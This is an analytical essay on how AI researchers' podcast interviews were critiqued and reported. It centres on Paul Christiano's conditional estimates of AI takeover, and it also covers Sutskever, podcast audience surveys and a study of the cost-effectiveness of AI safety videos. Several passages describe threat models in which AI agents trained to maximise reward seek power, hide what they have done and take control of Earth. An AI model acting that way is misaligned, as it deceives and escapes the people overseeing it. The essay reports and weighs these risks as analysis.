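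Zitron is right that training is a permanent cost, and an investor shouldn't be reassured by a model that was profitable on its own. But Amodei's argument doesn't require training to stop. In his example, each model earns three times what it cost, while the next one costs ten times as much. If costs grew less than threefold from one model to the next, the company would make money. The real dispute is whether cost growth will slow that much before investors lose patience, and whether each model can keep earning three times its cost despite competition.

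In *Anthropic Is Not Profitable Unless You Remove Its Costs* (May 2026), Zitron attacked Anthropic's claim that it would make a profit in the second quarter, attributing the expected profit to a discount on computing from SpaceX. He was wrong to write that the company had no path to profitability. Anthropic's securities filing that November reported an operating profit for the second quarter, followed by an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

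### Sutskever and the end of scaling

In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, the most quoted claim is that researchers spent 2012 to 2020 trying out ideas, and that from 2020 to 2025 companies mostly scaled up a single method, pre-training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. That text will run out, and Sutskever doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, so he said the field was going back to research, "just with big computers".

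Sutskever's main complaint was that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that what they learn in one task carries over poorly to others. He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world with one who practises for 100 hours, also does very well, and will probably have the better career. He thinks AI models are like the first student, only more so, because companies train them on every competition problem they can find.

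Gary Marcus was delighted by Sutskever's interview with Patel. He had already told *Communications of the ACM* that language models had reached a "point of diminishing returns" (Hoffmann, *Not on the Best Path*). In *A trillion dollars is a terrible thing to waste*, Marcus said that essentially everything in the interview was in articles he had published in 2018 and 2022. He also credited other neglected critics, including the linguist Emily Bender, who had complained for years that language models were sucking the oxygen from the room. Sutskever now told Patel that scaling had "sucked out all the air". Marcus roughly estimated that the field had spent about a trillion dollars learning what its critics had already published.

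Marcus and Sutskever agree that the models generalise badly and that new ideas are needed. Marcus also claimed Sutskever as an ally on other points, including the view that AI needs more built-in knowledge, but Sutskever's position is quite different. He did suggest that evolution gave people good vision and perhaps their emotions. However, he argued that maths and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, so people must simply be better at learning than the models are. When Patel wondered whether one technique might be too hard for a neural network to learn, Sutskever accused him of a "lack of faith in deep learning".

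Sutskever then posted a clarification on X. According to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), he "walks back" his comments by saying that scaling will keep bringing improvements and won't stall, but that something important will still be missing. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* (2025), a sceptical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reads the clarification as a restatement of what he had said in the interview. The transcript supports the forum post. Sutskever had already told Patel that a hundredfold increase "would be different, for sure", so he was mostly correcting the coverage.

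Mowshowitz had the opposite objection. He suspected that research had continued in the background all along, and found it odd that when someone says AI needs another breakthrough, people assume there won't be one. Sutskever himself expected that within five to 20 years there would be a system that could learn to surpass human ability.

A year later, Sutskever's clarified claim looks more accurate than Marcus's reading of it. The models kept improving fast enough to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. But in November 2026 Patel still complained that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor", which is close to what Sutskever meant when he said something was missing.

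#### How anyone would build it

Mowshowitz accepts that superintelligence is coming and argues about whether the plans for it are any good. Other critics think the guests haven't earned the right to discuss those plans. *Sutskever Refuses to Answer the Q*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes leading figures in AI for spending little time on how anyone will build an AGI and a lot on what life with one would be like. It quotes Sutskever's admission that he was discussing systems "that we don't know how to build".

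The complaint about time is unfair to this interview, because roughly the first 35 minutes are about how models learn and why they learn badly. But the complaint about the missing answer is correct, since Patel asked how to change training so that models learn as people do and Sutskever didn't tell him. Sutskever said he had many opinions, but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely", and this was one of them.

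His one argument was that people learn well, so a machine that learns well must be possible. That is a good reason to think somebody could build one eventually, but it doesn't support an estimate of five to 20 years over one of 50. He gave no calculation for the dates.

*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* suggests that Sutskever's secrecy may be hiding a lack of ideas. That is only a guess, but outsiders can't rule it out, and investors have given his company $3 billion. Mowshowitz is in a poor position to object, because he also keeps ideas to himself, which prevents readers from checking them. In his commentary, he responded to essentially the same question in the transcript by joking that he doesn't do "$100m/year jobs for free", and in the Amodei post he replaced his solution to another learning problem with "[CENSORED]".

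#### The man who couldn't choose his socks

Sutskever told Patel about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man still spoke well and did fine on tests, but he took hours to choose a pair of socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that emotions may work like what AI researchers call a value function, a running estimate of whether things are going well. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, but most AI training, as he described it, scores only the final result.

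Mowshowitz summarised this as a case in which a man lost his emotions and in many ways "things remained fine", presented as evidence of how robust evolution is. That is close to the reverse of the story. A few lines later, in a comment of his own, he agreed with Sutskever without realising it, saying that a person who loses emotions he was relying on will have a big problem.

*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* recounts the story accurately and raises better questions about it: whether the man lost all emotion or only some, and whether the damage could have harmed his thinking directly. Sutskever was recalling something he had once read and wasn't sure whether the cause was a stroke or an accident, so the case illustrates his idea but is weak evidence for it.

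Sutskever said that companies now use more computing power on reinforcement learning than on pre-training, "based on what people say on Twitter". The forum post quotes that qualification and calls the source sketchy. Mowshowitz left it out and stated the claim as fact.

The post then misapplies the figure. It argues that if the two kinds of training already use about the same amount of computing power, ten times as much reinforcement learning would need about ten times the total. The total would actually rise to about five and a half times its current level, since the pre-training half wouldn't grow. The argument still holds, because that is a very large increase.

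#### Sutskever's plan for safety

Patel asked how Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, planned to make very powerful AI go well. Sutskever said he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually, because even most researchers can't imagine very powerful systems until they see them. He expected rival laboratories to cooperate more as AI's power became obvious, and to converge on a strategy. He also suggested building an AI that cares about all sentient life, which he thought might be easier than building one that cares only about people.

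Mowshowitz called this a plan to muddle through. He argued that by the time everyone can see AI's power, it may be too late to do anything about it, and that an AI with no special concern for people has no reason to keep them in charge. He also pointed out that even if every laboratory comes to want a superintelligence that cares about people, they may still have no method for building one. He did credit Sutskever for admitting that he didn't like any of the long-term outcomes he could think of.

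The point about goals and methods is right, and Sutskever had no answer to it. Patel had offered the best defence of gradual release when he said that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer because people used them, found the faults and fixed them. That approach works as long as somebody is still able to fix the faults after they appear, which Mowshowitz doubts.

Sutskever's guess about how people would behave has proved somewhat more accurate. Mowshowitz said laboratories hadn't so far become more responsible as AI advanced. Ten months later, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman and Musk endorsed it. Endorsing a slowdown is much easier than slowing down, but it is a step in the direction Sutskever predicted.

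### When the guest or the host replies

Guests seldom answer these posts in detail. An early, partial exception came in 2024, when Mowshowitz wrote about Patel's interview with Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University. Mowshowitz thought Cowen had misinterpreted several statements, in ways he found "extremely frustrating" and had not seen from Cowen on other subjects. He corrected them at length, and said he hoped for common ground but hadn't found a way to reach it.

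Cowen linked to the critique on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in *Zvi Mowshowitz covers my podcast with Dwarkesh Patel*. He called the critique "very long, very detailed, and very good" and reproduced the passage about his own misreadings. This was generous, and it sent his readers to the criticism. But he didn't say whether he accepted any of the corrections, so the post didn't help readers learn whether he or Mowshowitz was right about AI.

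In November 2026, Patel gave substantive answers to objections to his essay on recursive self-improvement. He had moved his forecast for superintelligence from a much later date to 2030 or earlier. Max Farrens, the general manager, read the objections aloud and said when he didn't understand an answer.

Cindy Wu raised the most searching objection, writing on X that Patel had skipped the hard part. An AI can improve itself only if it has a measure of improvement to optimize. But a system that optimizes a measure tends to find ways of scoring well without getting better at what people cared about, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Wu argued that most of the work of building AGI is turning a vague idea like intelligence into a measure that is hard to game.

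Patel replied that good targets exist. A developer can measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open maths problems it solves. He also proposed training an AI only on writing from before 1700 and timing how long it takes to work out general relativity. He argued that improvements in learning methods for one task carry over to others. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it turned out to be good at writing and producing images too.

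This answers only part of Wu's objection. It is hard to cheat at predicting unseen text, but a laboratory that trained its models to master new video games might end up with models that excel only at new video games. Patel answers that intelligence is general, so gains in one area show up in others, but this is more or less the claim Wu was questioning. A year earlier, Sutskever had told Patel that models could become superb at programming contests and remain poor programmers.

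Farrens had asked where the training data for all this progress would come from. Patel had evidence from a study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that compared public training datasets from 2019 to 2026 with model designs from the same years. They spent between tens of thousands of dollars and $100,000 on computing, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because people got better at filtering it and at generating artificial text. AI researchers can do both without expert knowledge of any other field, so an AI that is good at AI research could do the same.

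Patel answered a critic with an experiment, which few podcast hosts do, but it covers only public data and pre-training. For the later stages of training, companies seem to want outside expertise. Labelbox, a sponsor of Patel's interview with Amodei, advertises training tasks written by a "massive network of subject-matter experts". If laboratories need doctors and lawyers to write those tasks, an automated AI researcher would need them too. Patel chose which objections to answer, and Wu wasn't there to raise this one.

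### Fast, detailed and unedited

These posts have the advantage of speed. The Effective Altruism Forum had a detailed response to Sutskever on the day of the interview, before The Decoder's news story. An academic journal would have taken months, and by then the laboratories would have released new models and Sutskever might have changed his mind. The posts also cover dozens of claims that no newspaper has room for, including some about training methods that a general reporter might not recognise as controversial.

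The critics tend to find support for what they already believed. Mowshowitz told Labenz that for more than a decade he had expected AI to turn out badly unless people acted to prevent it, and he faults both interviews for taking the danger too lightly. Marcus read Sutskever's remarks as repeating points from his own articles. Zitron sells subscriptions to a newsletter whose piece on Anthropic has "Hater's Guide" in its title, so his readers would expect him to be critical. This doesn't make the critics' arguments wrong, but a reader who follows only one of them will hear about only one kind of mistake.

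Many of these people know each other. In *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*, Labenz welcomed "my friend" Mowshowitz for a record tenth appearance on his show. Both became interested in AI through an online debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Mowshowitz has been a guest on podcasts like the ones he reviews. He calls some of Patel's episodes "self-recommending", so they get thousands of words of scrutiny, while interviews on less fashionable shows may get none. Although he and Patel are friends, he has dismissed Patel's views on diffusion in front of the same readers. The greater risk is that people who have argued with each other for years stop noticing the assumptions they share. Sceptics, even rude ones, are useful here because they ask whether anyone knows how to build the AI under discussion, which Mowshowitz was never likely to ask.

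These writers publish without an editor. A fact-checker using the transcript would probably have caught the misplaced quotation from Amodei, the reversed story about the man with brain damage and the missing words about Twitter. All three errors are in Mowshowitz's summaries, not his comments. Readers know to argue with the comments, but they have been told that the summaries are just what the guest said.

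## One interview followed into the news

On 16 November 2026, Patel released a 99-minute interview with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit two months earlier. Christiano gave several probabilities for the coming year, under differing assumptions. Over the next three weeks, a news site, several newsletter writers and a CNN anchor covered his warnings, some without mentioning the assumptions.

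Christiano had also published a written statement in September and given three public lectures the week before the interview. This lets readers compare what happened to his words in three formats, but it also means some of what people repeated afterwards never came from the podcast.

### Christiano's jobs

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He founded and heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He also worked at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluated advanced models and has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

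In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company, announced that he would join its board and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI. He is a non-voting observer on the company's own board. He is still a senior adviser at CAISI, where he takes no part in model evaluations or anything that concerns OpenAI.

Journalists and hosts often got part of this wrong. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) listed Christiano on both boards and described his government work in the past tense. Patel introduced him as a former head of the government institute and didn't mention that he still advised its successor. The AI Safety Foundation, the organiser of his lectures, gives his old post as technical director in *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*. Many people also shortened his new role to "OpenAI board member", but he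 had used the same shorthand in the title of his own statement.

Patel writes in his summary that Christiano was speaking "as a private citizen", so listeners shouldn't treat his estimates as OpenAI's. But he presumably can't set aside what he learns on the safety committee, and outsiders can't tell whether any of it affected his estimates.

### The statement and the lectures

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote on 9 September that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. OpenAI had predicted that AI might be able to do all AI research within 18 months. Christiano thought this could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. Once AI could do all AI research, he expected that six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the field had made since the transformer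 was invented nearly a decade earlier, and that the result would be superintelligence.

Developers train AI agents to maximise reward, and he thought this could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. He had joined the board because OpenAI could reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion". He asked the public to judge all developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

In a footnote, he estimated a 4% risk over the next year and 15% over the next three. He explained that these numbers expressed his beliefs and did not come from a model that gives precise or stable results.

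The next day, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quoted him as warning that "most people could die". In the statement, that warning was conditional on permanently losing control of a superintelligence, which he expected only if developers built one without more robust alignment. The quotation omitted both conditions even though it came from a carefully written text, so the problem isn't limited to long conversations.

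Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton hosted the lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November. Christiano began the first by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By this he meant that AI systems would control Earth as humans do today, and that anyone who wanted to stop them, even Donald Trump, would be as powerless as a private person trying to stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying the chance was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He hoped the true figure was lower because governments would intervene.

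Wells's subtitle is "AI will probably kill most of us", which he attributes to a top researcher, but Christiano hadn't said that. He gave roughly even odds of a takeover at full speed, and thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during one. If "reasonably likely" means 60%, the chance of a takeover in which many people die is about 30%, whereas Wells wrote that most people probably will. Christiano did say that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, but the most likely of many causes can still have a less than even chance. The article itself quotes him at length, including his conditions.

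Coverage of the lectures also varied in how it described him. Shivaune Field's *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, 2026) labelled him "formerly of OpenAI" and left out the coin flip. In Canada, BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) put the board seat in its headline and listed his other current jobs, including the government one. Readers of the Forbes report could easily have taken him for another former employee, without learning that he helps oversee the company.

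### What he told Patel

In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) asked Christiano how likely AI was to take over within the next six to 12 months. The three parts of his reply are in the last three rows of this table, below his earlier figures.

| Date | Event | Period | Assumption about development | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Catastrophic loss of control | One year | None: all things considered | 4% |
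| 9 September | Catastrophic loss of control | Three years | None: all things considered | 15% |
| 9 November | Takeover | Three years | As fast as possible | "something like a coin flip" |
| 16 November | Takeover | One year | None stated | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| 16 November | Takeover | One year | Full speed, without precautions that slow it much | "significantly more than" 10% |
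| 16 November | Superintelligence | One year | Current trajectory, with no slowing | "maybe a 1/3 chance" |

His three-year estimate of 15% allows for the possibility that companies or governments slow things down, and the 50% he gave two months later assumes that they don't, so the table doesn't show that his estimate rose.

Even the one-year estimate may have risen less than it seems. Someone who says "more like 10% than 1%" is probably comparing ratios, and by ratio any number above about 3% is closer to 10% than to 1%. That includes his September figure of 4%. He had clearly become more worried, since he told Patel that the danger had been on his mind "especially over the last few weeks", but his words don't show that his estimate had more than doubled.

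He also proposed that the laboratories stop improving their training algorithms until they can keep the results from being stolen. He worried that a company might build something dangerous and want to slow down, but find that it couldn't because China or another adversary had stolen the model or the methods and would race ahead. As evidence, he said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, a report for The Next Web).

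Christiano thought that fixing the security would take at least months, possibly six to twelve. He admitted that few people share his view, though he thought a pause was reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to one. The argument about theft is clever because it should appeal to people who care more about competition with China than about AI takeover. If China can steal each improvement, a company that makes one gains little lead. The argument would be less persuasive if another strong laboratory carried on, since OpenAI and Anthropic would then fall behind even if nobody stole anything.

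### Working with conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast is a probability that holds only if something else is true. Two of Christiano's figures depend on nearly the same condition, that developers don't slow down, so it is fair to combine them. Suppose that AI can take over within the year only if superintelligence arrives within the year. Then, at full speed:

chance of takeover = chance of superintelligence × chance of takeover if superintelligence arrives

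Christiano put the first of these at significantly more than 10% and the second at about a third. Dividing 10% by a third gives 30%, so he must think that a superintelligence, if it arrives, has more than a 30% chance of taking over by the end of the year. That chance is 45% if "significantly more than 10%" means 15%, and 60% if it means 20%.

A 30% chance is alarming, but it may look low coming from someone who had just described superintelligence as AI that humans would have "very little chance of competing with" or controlling. The deadline may partly explain the figure. A system that arrives in the eleventh month would have only a few weeks to take over before the period covered by the estimate ends. A superintelligence might also not try to take over. But if weaker AI could take over too, it would account for part of the 10%, and the 30% would be too high.

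The same calculation would be wrong for his overall figure, which is also about 10% and would again give 30%. The overall figure applies whether or not developers slow down, while the one-third chance of superintelligence applies only if they don't.

Some invented numbers show the size of the error:

| | Chance of this future | Superintelligence within a year | Takeover within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
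| Developers go at full speed | 60% | 33.3% | 15% |
| Developers slow down | 40% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Overall | 100% | 22% | 10% |

In this example, the overall risk of takeover is 10%, as Christiano said, because 60% of 15% is 9% and 40% of 2.5% is 1%. The overall chance of superintelligence is 22%, since developers might slow down. Dividing 10% by 22% gives a 45% chance of takeover if superintelligence arrives. Someone who divided by a third instead would get 30%, which is much too low. Christiano didn't say how likely he thinks a slowdown is, so nobody can do the correct calculation with his real numbers.

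### From the transcript to television

Patel called the episode "We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government". The title includes no probability or condition, and it is about what AI might be able to do rather than what it will do. It is still fair, because Christiano had said it was urgent to find out whether AI that could overthrow the government was three, six or 12 months away.

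In the summary below the title, Patel restored the condition ("absent any slowing down") and gave the chance of superintelligence as one in three, without Christiano's "maybe". He left out the risk of takeover, even though he had asked for that number himself. (He also wrote that Christiano "invented RLHF", having said in his spoken introduction that Christiano helped invent it.)

The Next Web published its article the next day. Fortune (2023) had already built a story around Christiano's comments on the *Bankless* podcast about AI taking control of humanity. He was a former OpenAI employee at the time. The board seat made the new interview a bigger story, and Constantin put the seat first in the headline.

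The headline put the risk "next year at about 10%". That was a good figure to choose because it is the only one of the three that is unconditional. But "about 10%" is more exact than what Christiano said, and in November many readers would take "next year" to mean 2027, when he meant the following 12 months. The disclaimer that he spoke as a private citizen is directly below the headline. The article also includes both full-speed figures with their conditions, so someone who read all of it would have understood his position well.

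Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, responded the same day in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026). He wrote that disaster might plausibly come within six to 12 months "unless we take very quick action", and that Christiano was careful to stress how uncertain the timing is. He gave no percentages. This may be a better way to pass on a guess than repeating "10%", which looks calculated.

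Häggström told readers that Christiano's words carry weight because he is a respected researcher who used to head AI safety at the government institute. He didn't mention the OpenAI board. Readers would have wanted to know about that, whether it made them trust Christiano more for his inside view or wonder about his loyalties.

Mowshowitz published his commentary on 20 November and wrote in its introduction that going ahead at full speed carries a 50% chance of disaster. Christiano does not mention 50% in the part of the conversation where he gives Patel his probabilities. The number almost certainly comes from the coin flip in the first Toronto lecture, since Mowshowitz links to all three lectures a few lines later. It could also come from Patel's summary, where Patel reports that Christiano gives no single current approach to controlling superintelligence better than even odds, but that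 claim is about research methods.

If Mowshowitz was referring to the coin flip, he kept the condition but left out the three-year period. The preceding sentence is about the next six to 12 months, so a reader could easily think that Christiano expects a 50% chance of disaster within a year. Christiano's other figures rule this out. If takeover requires superintelligence, and superintelligence has a one-third chance of arriving within a year, the chance of takeover in that year can't be more than a third.

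Mowshowitz also changed the proposal, writing that the pause should last until both security and alignment are ready. Patel, Constantin and Häggström all give better security as the condition for ending it. The difference is big because Christiano thought the security could be fixed in perhaps six to 12 months, while nobody knows how long alignment will take. Mowshowitz quotes the passage with the probabilities in full further down, so a careful reader could catch the mistake about the 50%.

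A few days later, CNN's Anderson Cooper interviewed Christiano on television. *He Told Anderson Cooper the Weapon, the Motive, and the Victim* (Hopkins, 2026), a newsletter post of 7 December, dates the interview to 13 days earlier, or about 24 November. Cooper opened by reading Christiano a quotation of his own. It appears to have been the line from the first lecture about how most people in the room would probably die, rather than anything from the podcast.

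Hopkins turned the line into "AI is the most likely thing to kill you" and attributed it to an OpenAI board member. Christiano, speaking in Toronto, had been talking about most of the people in one theatre. The claim is very unlikely to be true for an 85-year-old television viewer, even if Christiano is right about everything else, because heart disease and cancer are much more likely to kill that viewer first. Hopkins also described the interview as a plea from inside the AI industry, which is accurate, but Christiano had told Patel's audience that he wasn't speaking for the company.

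### Objections to the estimate

Some readers suspected from the start that the board seat would make Christiano less frank. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, one complained that he had softened his writing even further at a time when newspapers were reporting on rogue AIs. Another replied that the statement was stark by Christiano's standards. This commenter thought that becoming a director may have softened it, but that the danger was now so close that the result was harsher anyway. The reply looks better in hindsight, because two months after joining, Christiano publicly told OpenAI to stop some of its most important research, though he might have said more without the seat.

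A more serious problem is that other well-informed people expect all this to take much longer. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, said he thought AI might fully automate AI research by 2030 or 2031 and reach superintelligence by 2032 or 2033. He is also very worried, and put the chance of some form of takeover by 2040 at 35% to 40%. The median expert on the LEAP panel has a longer timeline still, with an implied 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

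Christiano answers that things have changed since those people gave their forecasts. In his second lecture, BetaKit reports, he argued that AI had produced more advances in mathematics during October than the previous decade had, and asked what would happen if the same happened in machine learning. He conceded that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on scarce computing power, but pointed out that it also gets far more investment.

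The comparison supports part of his case by showing that AI can go from occasional successes to a great many in a few weeks, which many forecasters didn't expect. But an AI system can check a proof by reasoning about it, whereas testing a new training method requires training a model, which takes time and a lot of chips. Researchers in the confidential interviews had raised the same obstacle. What happened in October is a good reason to take a very fast takeoff seriously, but it isn't enough to put the probability at one in three.

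Christiano didn't derive that number when he gave it to Patel, either. In September he had warned that his estimates didn't come from a model, and the same presumably applies to the later ones. They show how worried a well-informed person is, but they can't settle an argument with Greenblatt, who is also well informed. A reader had asked under the September statement what "superintelligence" means. Two months later, Christiano described it to Patel in the usual broad terms, which are too vague for anyone to recognise such a system in time to check the forecast.

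### What a single case can show

Titles, subtitles and opening lines mostly left out Christiano's conditions, but the longer text underneath usually kept them. One case can prove that this happens and show exactly where a change came in, as with Mowshowitz's 50%, but it can't show how often it happens. Christiano may also be unusually easy to report accurately, because he states his conditions aloud, and reporters can't keep conditions that a guest never states.

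It is also a poor case for judging the podcast's influence, because he gave much the same warning in a statement, three lectures and two interviews within about 11 weeks. The line Cooper read out seems to have come from a lecture, and nobody can say whether CNN would have invited him if he had never talked to Patel.

The case is interesting only because people wrote about it. Most long interviews get no headlines, so nobody has a chance to distort them. A proper study would choose a few dozen each of interviews, lectures and written statements before anyone knew which would make news, then count how many of the speakers' and writers' conditions still appeared in coverage a week later.

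## Who listens, and whether listening changes minds

Anderson Cooper's viewers could hear about Christiano's warning without listening to a podcast. Fewer people hear the interviews themselves. Nobody has counted these listeners directly, but surveys of news habits give a rough upper limit.

### Podcasts as a source of news

The latest large survey is Pew Research Center's *News Platform Fact Sheet* (2026), which covers 5,166 US adults questioned in the last week of August. It found that 10% often get news from podcasts, 22% sometimes do, 25% rarely do and 43% never do. Podcasts are therefore about as common a news source as email newsletters (34%) and much less common than television (63%). The figure for AI chatbots is 15%, up from 9% a year earlier. Verasight's *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source* (2026) reports nearly the same podcast results from 1,690 adults in June,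 with 11% often getting news from podcasts and 42% never doing so.

Other surveys worded the question differently and got quite different numbers. The Media Insight Project (2026) asked in February how many times a day or week people get news from each source. RedTech's *Fewer people across the world consume radio news* summarises the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of internet users in 48 countries, which asked about the previous week. The Reuters Institute's *The changing shape and new economics of news podcasting*, a separate study of the podcast business, looks at how many people rely on podcasts more than any other source and cites the research firm Edison on podcasts of every kind. *Podcasts and News Fact Sheet* (Coleman, 2025), another Pew publication, is the best source on preferences.

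| What the question counts | Share | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Any podcast, weekly, US | 45% | Edison, cited by the Reuters Institute |
| News from podcasts often or sometimes, US | 32% | Pew Research Center |
| News from podcasts at least once a week, US | 28% | Media Insight Project |
| A news podcast in the past week, US | 14% | RedTech |
| News from podcasts at least once a day, US | 13% | Media Insight Project |
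| A news podcast in the past week, 48 countries | 11% | RedTech |
| Podcasts preferred to every other news platform, US | 6% | Coleman |
| Podcasts as the main source of news, several countries | Under 2% | Reuters Institute |

The definition of news probably explains part of the gap between the two weekly US figures, 28% and 14%. The Media Insight Project told people to include sports, traffic, weather, lifestyle and education as news, so someone who listens to a football show every Monday counts toward the 28%.

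The definition is an even bigger problem for AI interviews. Someone who has heard every episode of Patel's show could truthfully say they never get news from podcasts, because a two-hour explanation of how models learn isn't what most people mean by news. None of the figures in the table is about AI. A pollster could measure the audience for these interviews much more accurately by asking people where they last heard an AI researcher talk for more than a few minutes.

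The share of US adults who get news from podcasts rose from 22% in 2020 to 32% in 2025, according to Coleman, and was still 32% in 2026. One flat year doesn't mean much, since the share also fell from 30% to 27% between 2023 and 2024 and then recovered.

Podcasts look much bigger when measured by hours of listening instead of number of listeners. According to Pew Research Center's *Study shows Americans now listen to podcasts more than talk radio*, Edison found that podcasts overtook talk radio in 2025, taking 40% of the time Americans aged 13 and over spend listening to speech, compared with 39% for talk radio. Yet more adults still get news from radio (44%) than from podcasts (32%). Both can be true because Edison's hours include comedy and true crime, and a small number of people can account for many hours of listening.

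### Specialists and everyone else

People who get news from podcasts are somewhat younger and better educated than average. In Coleman's figures, 39% of adults under 50 get news this way at least sometimes, compared with 24% of those aged 50 or over. The share is 38% among college graduates and 27% among people with no education beyond high school. Republicans and Democrats (including independents who lean towards each party) listen about equally, but 31% of Republicans who get news from podcasts trust it more than news from elsewhere, compared with 15% of Democrats who do. Overall, the share of listeners who trust podcast news more than other news is the same as the share who trust it less.

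Podcasts reach a broad public, but detailed shows about AI probably don't. Eileen Yam, who studies public opinion at Pew, told 80,000 Hours that the rich discussion of AI is happening in "elite circles" of insiders, industry leaders and policymakers, and she counted her interviewer among the insiders. She pointed out that about half of American adults have no college degree, so they haven't experienced the arrival of AI on campuses.

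The subscriber counts support her. If all of Patel's 1.4 million YouTube subscribers were American adults, they would make up about 0.5% of the country's roughly 270 million adults. Fridman's nearly five million would make up a little under 2%, and many of them subscribed to hear athletes or politicians. These counts don't measure listeners exactly, because some subscribers never watch and some listeners use only an audio app, which YouTube can't count. Publishers told the Reuters Institute that people still mostly listen to their news podcasts without the video.

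A small audience can matter a great deal if it includes the right people. Patel's most technical conversations are useful to people who train models for a living. If a researcher changes a plan because of an argument on the show, that may matter more than a million people hearing the argument and forgetting it. But a host can't tell from YouTube's public statistics whether any such researcher was listening, and a higher view count doesn't make that much more likely.

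The Reuters Institute also had 50 regular users of news podcasts in the United States, Britain and Norway keep diaries. They mostly used podcasts to add depth to facts they had read elsewhere. Some said that video made them feel closer to the people talking. The participants were self-selected enthusiasts, and the diaries covered news in general, but the pattern probably holds for AI too. Someone who chooses a two-hour interview with an AI researcher has usually thought about AI before. The interview may change how that person understands the subject, but most people must first hear elsewhere that AI might be dangerous.

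### Putting a price on a viewer's attention

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried in September 2025 to measure which AI safety videos make the best use of donors' money. Chen's organisation, Manifund, funds such videos, and Abramovitch recommends grants through it, so both wanted to know what the money had bought. Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, start with the minutes people spend watching and adjust them for quality:

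quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment of message

They then divide the result by what the videos cost. Abramovitch wrote a program to collect views and lengths from YouTube. When a creator didn't supply private data, Abramovitch generally assumed that the average viewer watches 33% of a video, a figure based on conversations with creators.

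The last three factors are his own judgements. Audience quality is 1 for a person picked at random from the world's population, and usually between 1 and 10 for a real audience. It is higher if viewers have influence or money, or are about to choose a career. An audience of only the US president might score a billion. Fidelity measures how well the video gets an important idea across, compared with the average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. If five minutes of a video convey as much as one minute of Miles's, its fidelity is one-fifth. Alignment of message runs from −1 to 1, where 1 is exactly what the donor wants people to hear and −1 is the opposite. A donor who wants people to change careers might give 0.5 to a video calling for a pause in AI development.

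By this measure, good channels produce between 150 and 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Chen and Abramovitch compare this with paying people to watch, where a dollar buys ten minutes at the average world income of about $6 an hour. A dollar spent on a Super Bowl advertisement buys about eight minutes, or 24 if an American audience is worth three times as much as a random one.

Part of the channels' advantage over paid viewers comes from the quality scores Abramovitch chose. He gave Miles's audience a 12, partly because some people told him they worked in AI safety at least partly because of Miles's videos. The scores may be right, but his sample favored the channels because he mostly asked people who were already interested in AI safety and couldn't hear from anyone who watched Miles and lost interest in the subject.

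#### Long podcasts, and one that did well

The best value came from well-produced videos of five to 30 minutes and from channels that earn money. Abramovitch says it didn't come from long podcasts or very short clips.

But one of the two moneymaking channels Abramovitch puts at the top is *The Cognitive Revolution*, Nathan Labenz's interview podcast. Its position depends heavily on how he treats advertising. He put the show's costs over two years at $750,000, including a generous allowance for Labenz's time, and subtracted $500,000 of revenue. Using the remaining $250,000 makes the show look three times as cost-effective as using the full cost would. This is sensible for a donor, because sponsors have already paid for most of the show, but it is a poor test of whether long interviews spread ideas efficiently, because the result also reflects the show's success as a business.

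The method also fails when a show makes a profit, because the show's net cost is then negative and dividing by it gives a meaningless answer. Abramovitch admits that Labenz's revenue "somewhat breaks" his formula.

#### Whether Patel belongs on the list

Patel's show isn't in the ranking, and Chen and Abramovitch argued about this for some time. Chen wanted to include it because it reaches important people. Abramovitch thought very few of its episodes were about AI safety, and when he informally asked people to name AI safety YouTubers, nobody named Patel.

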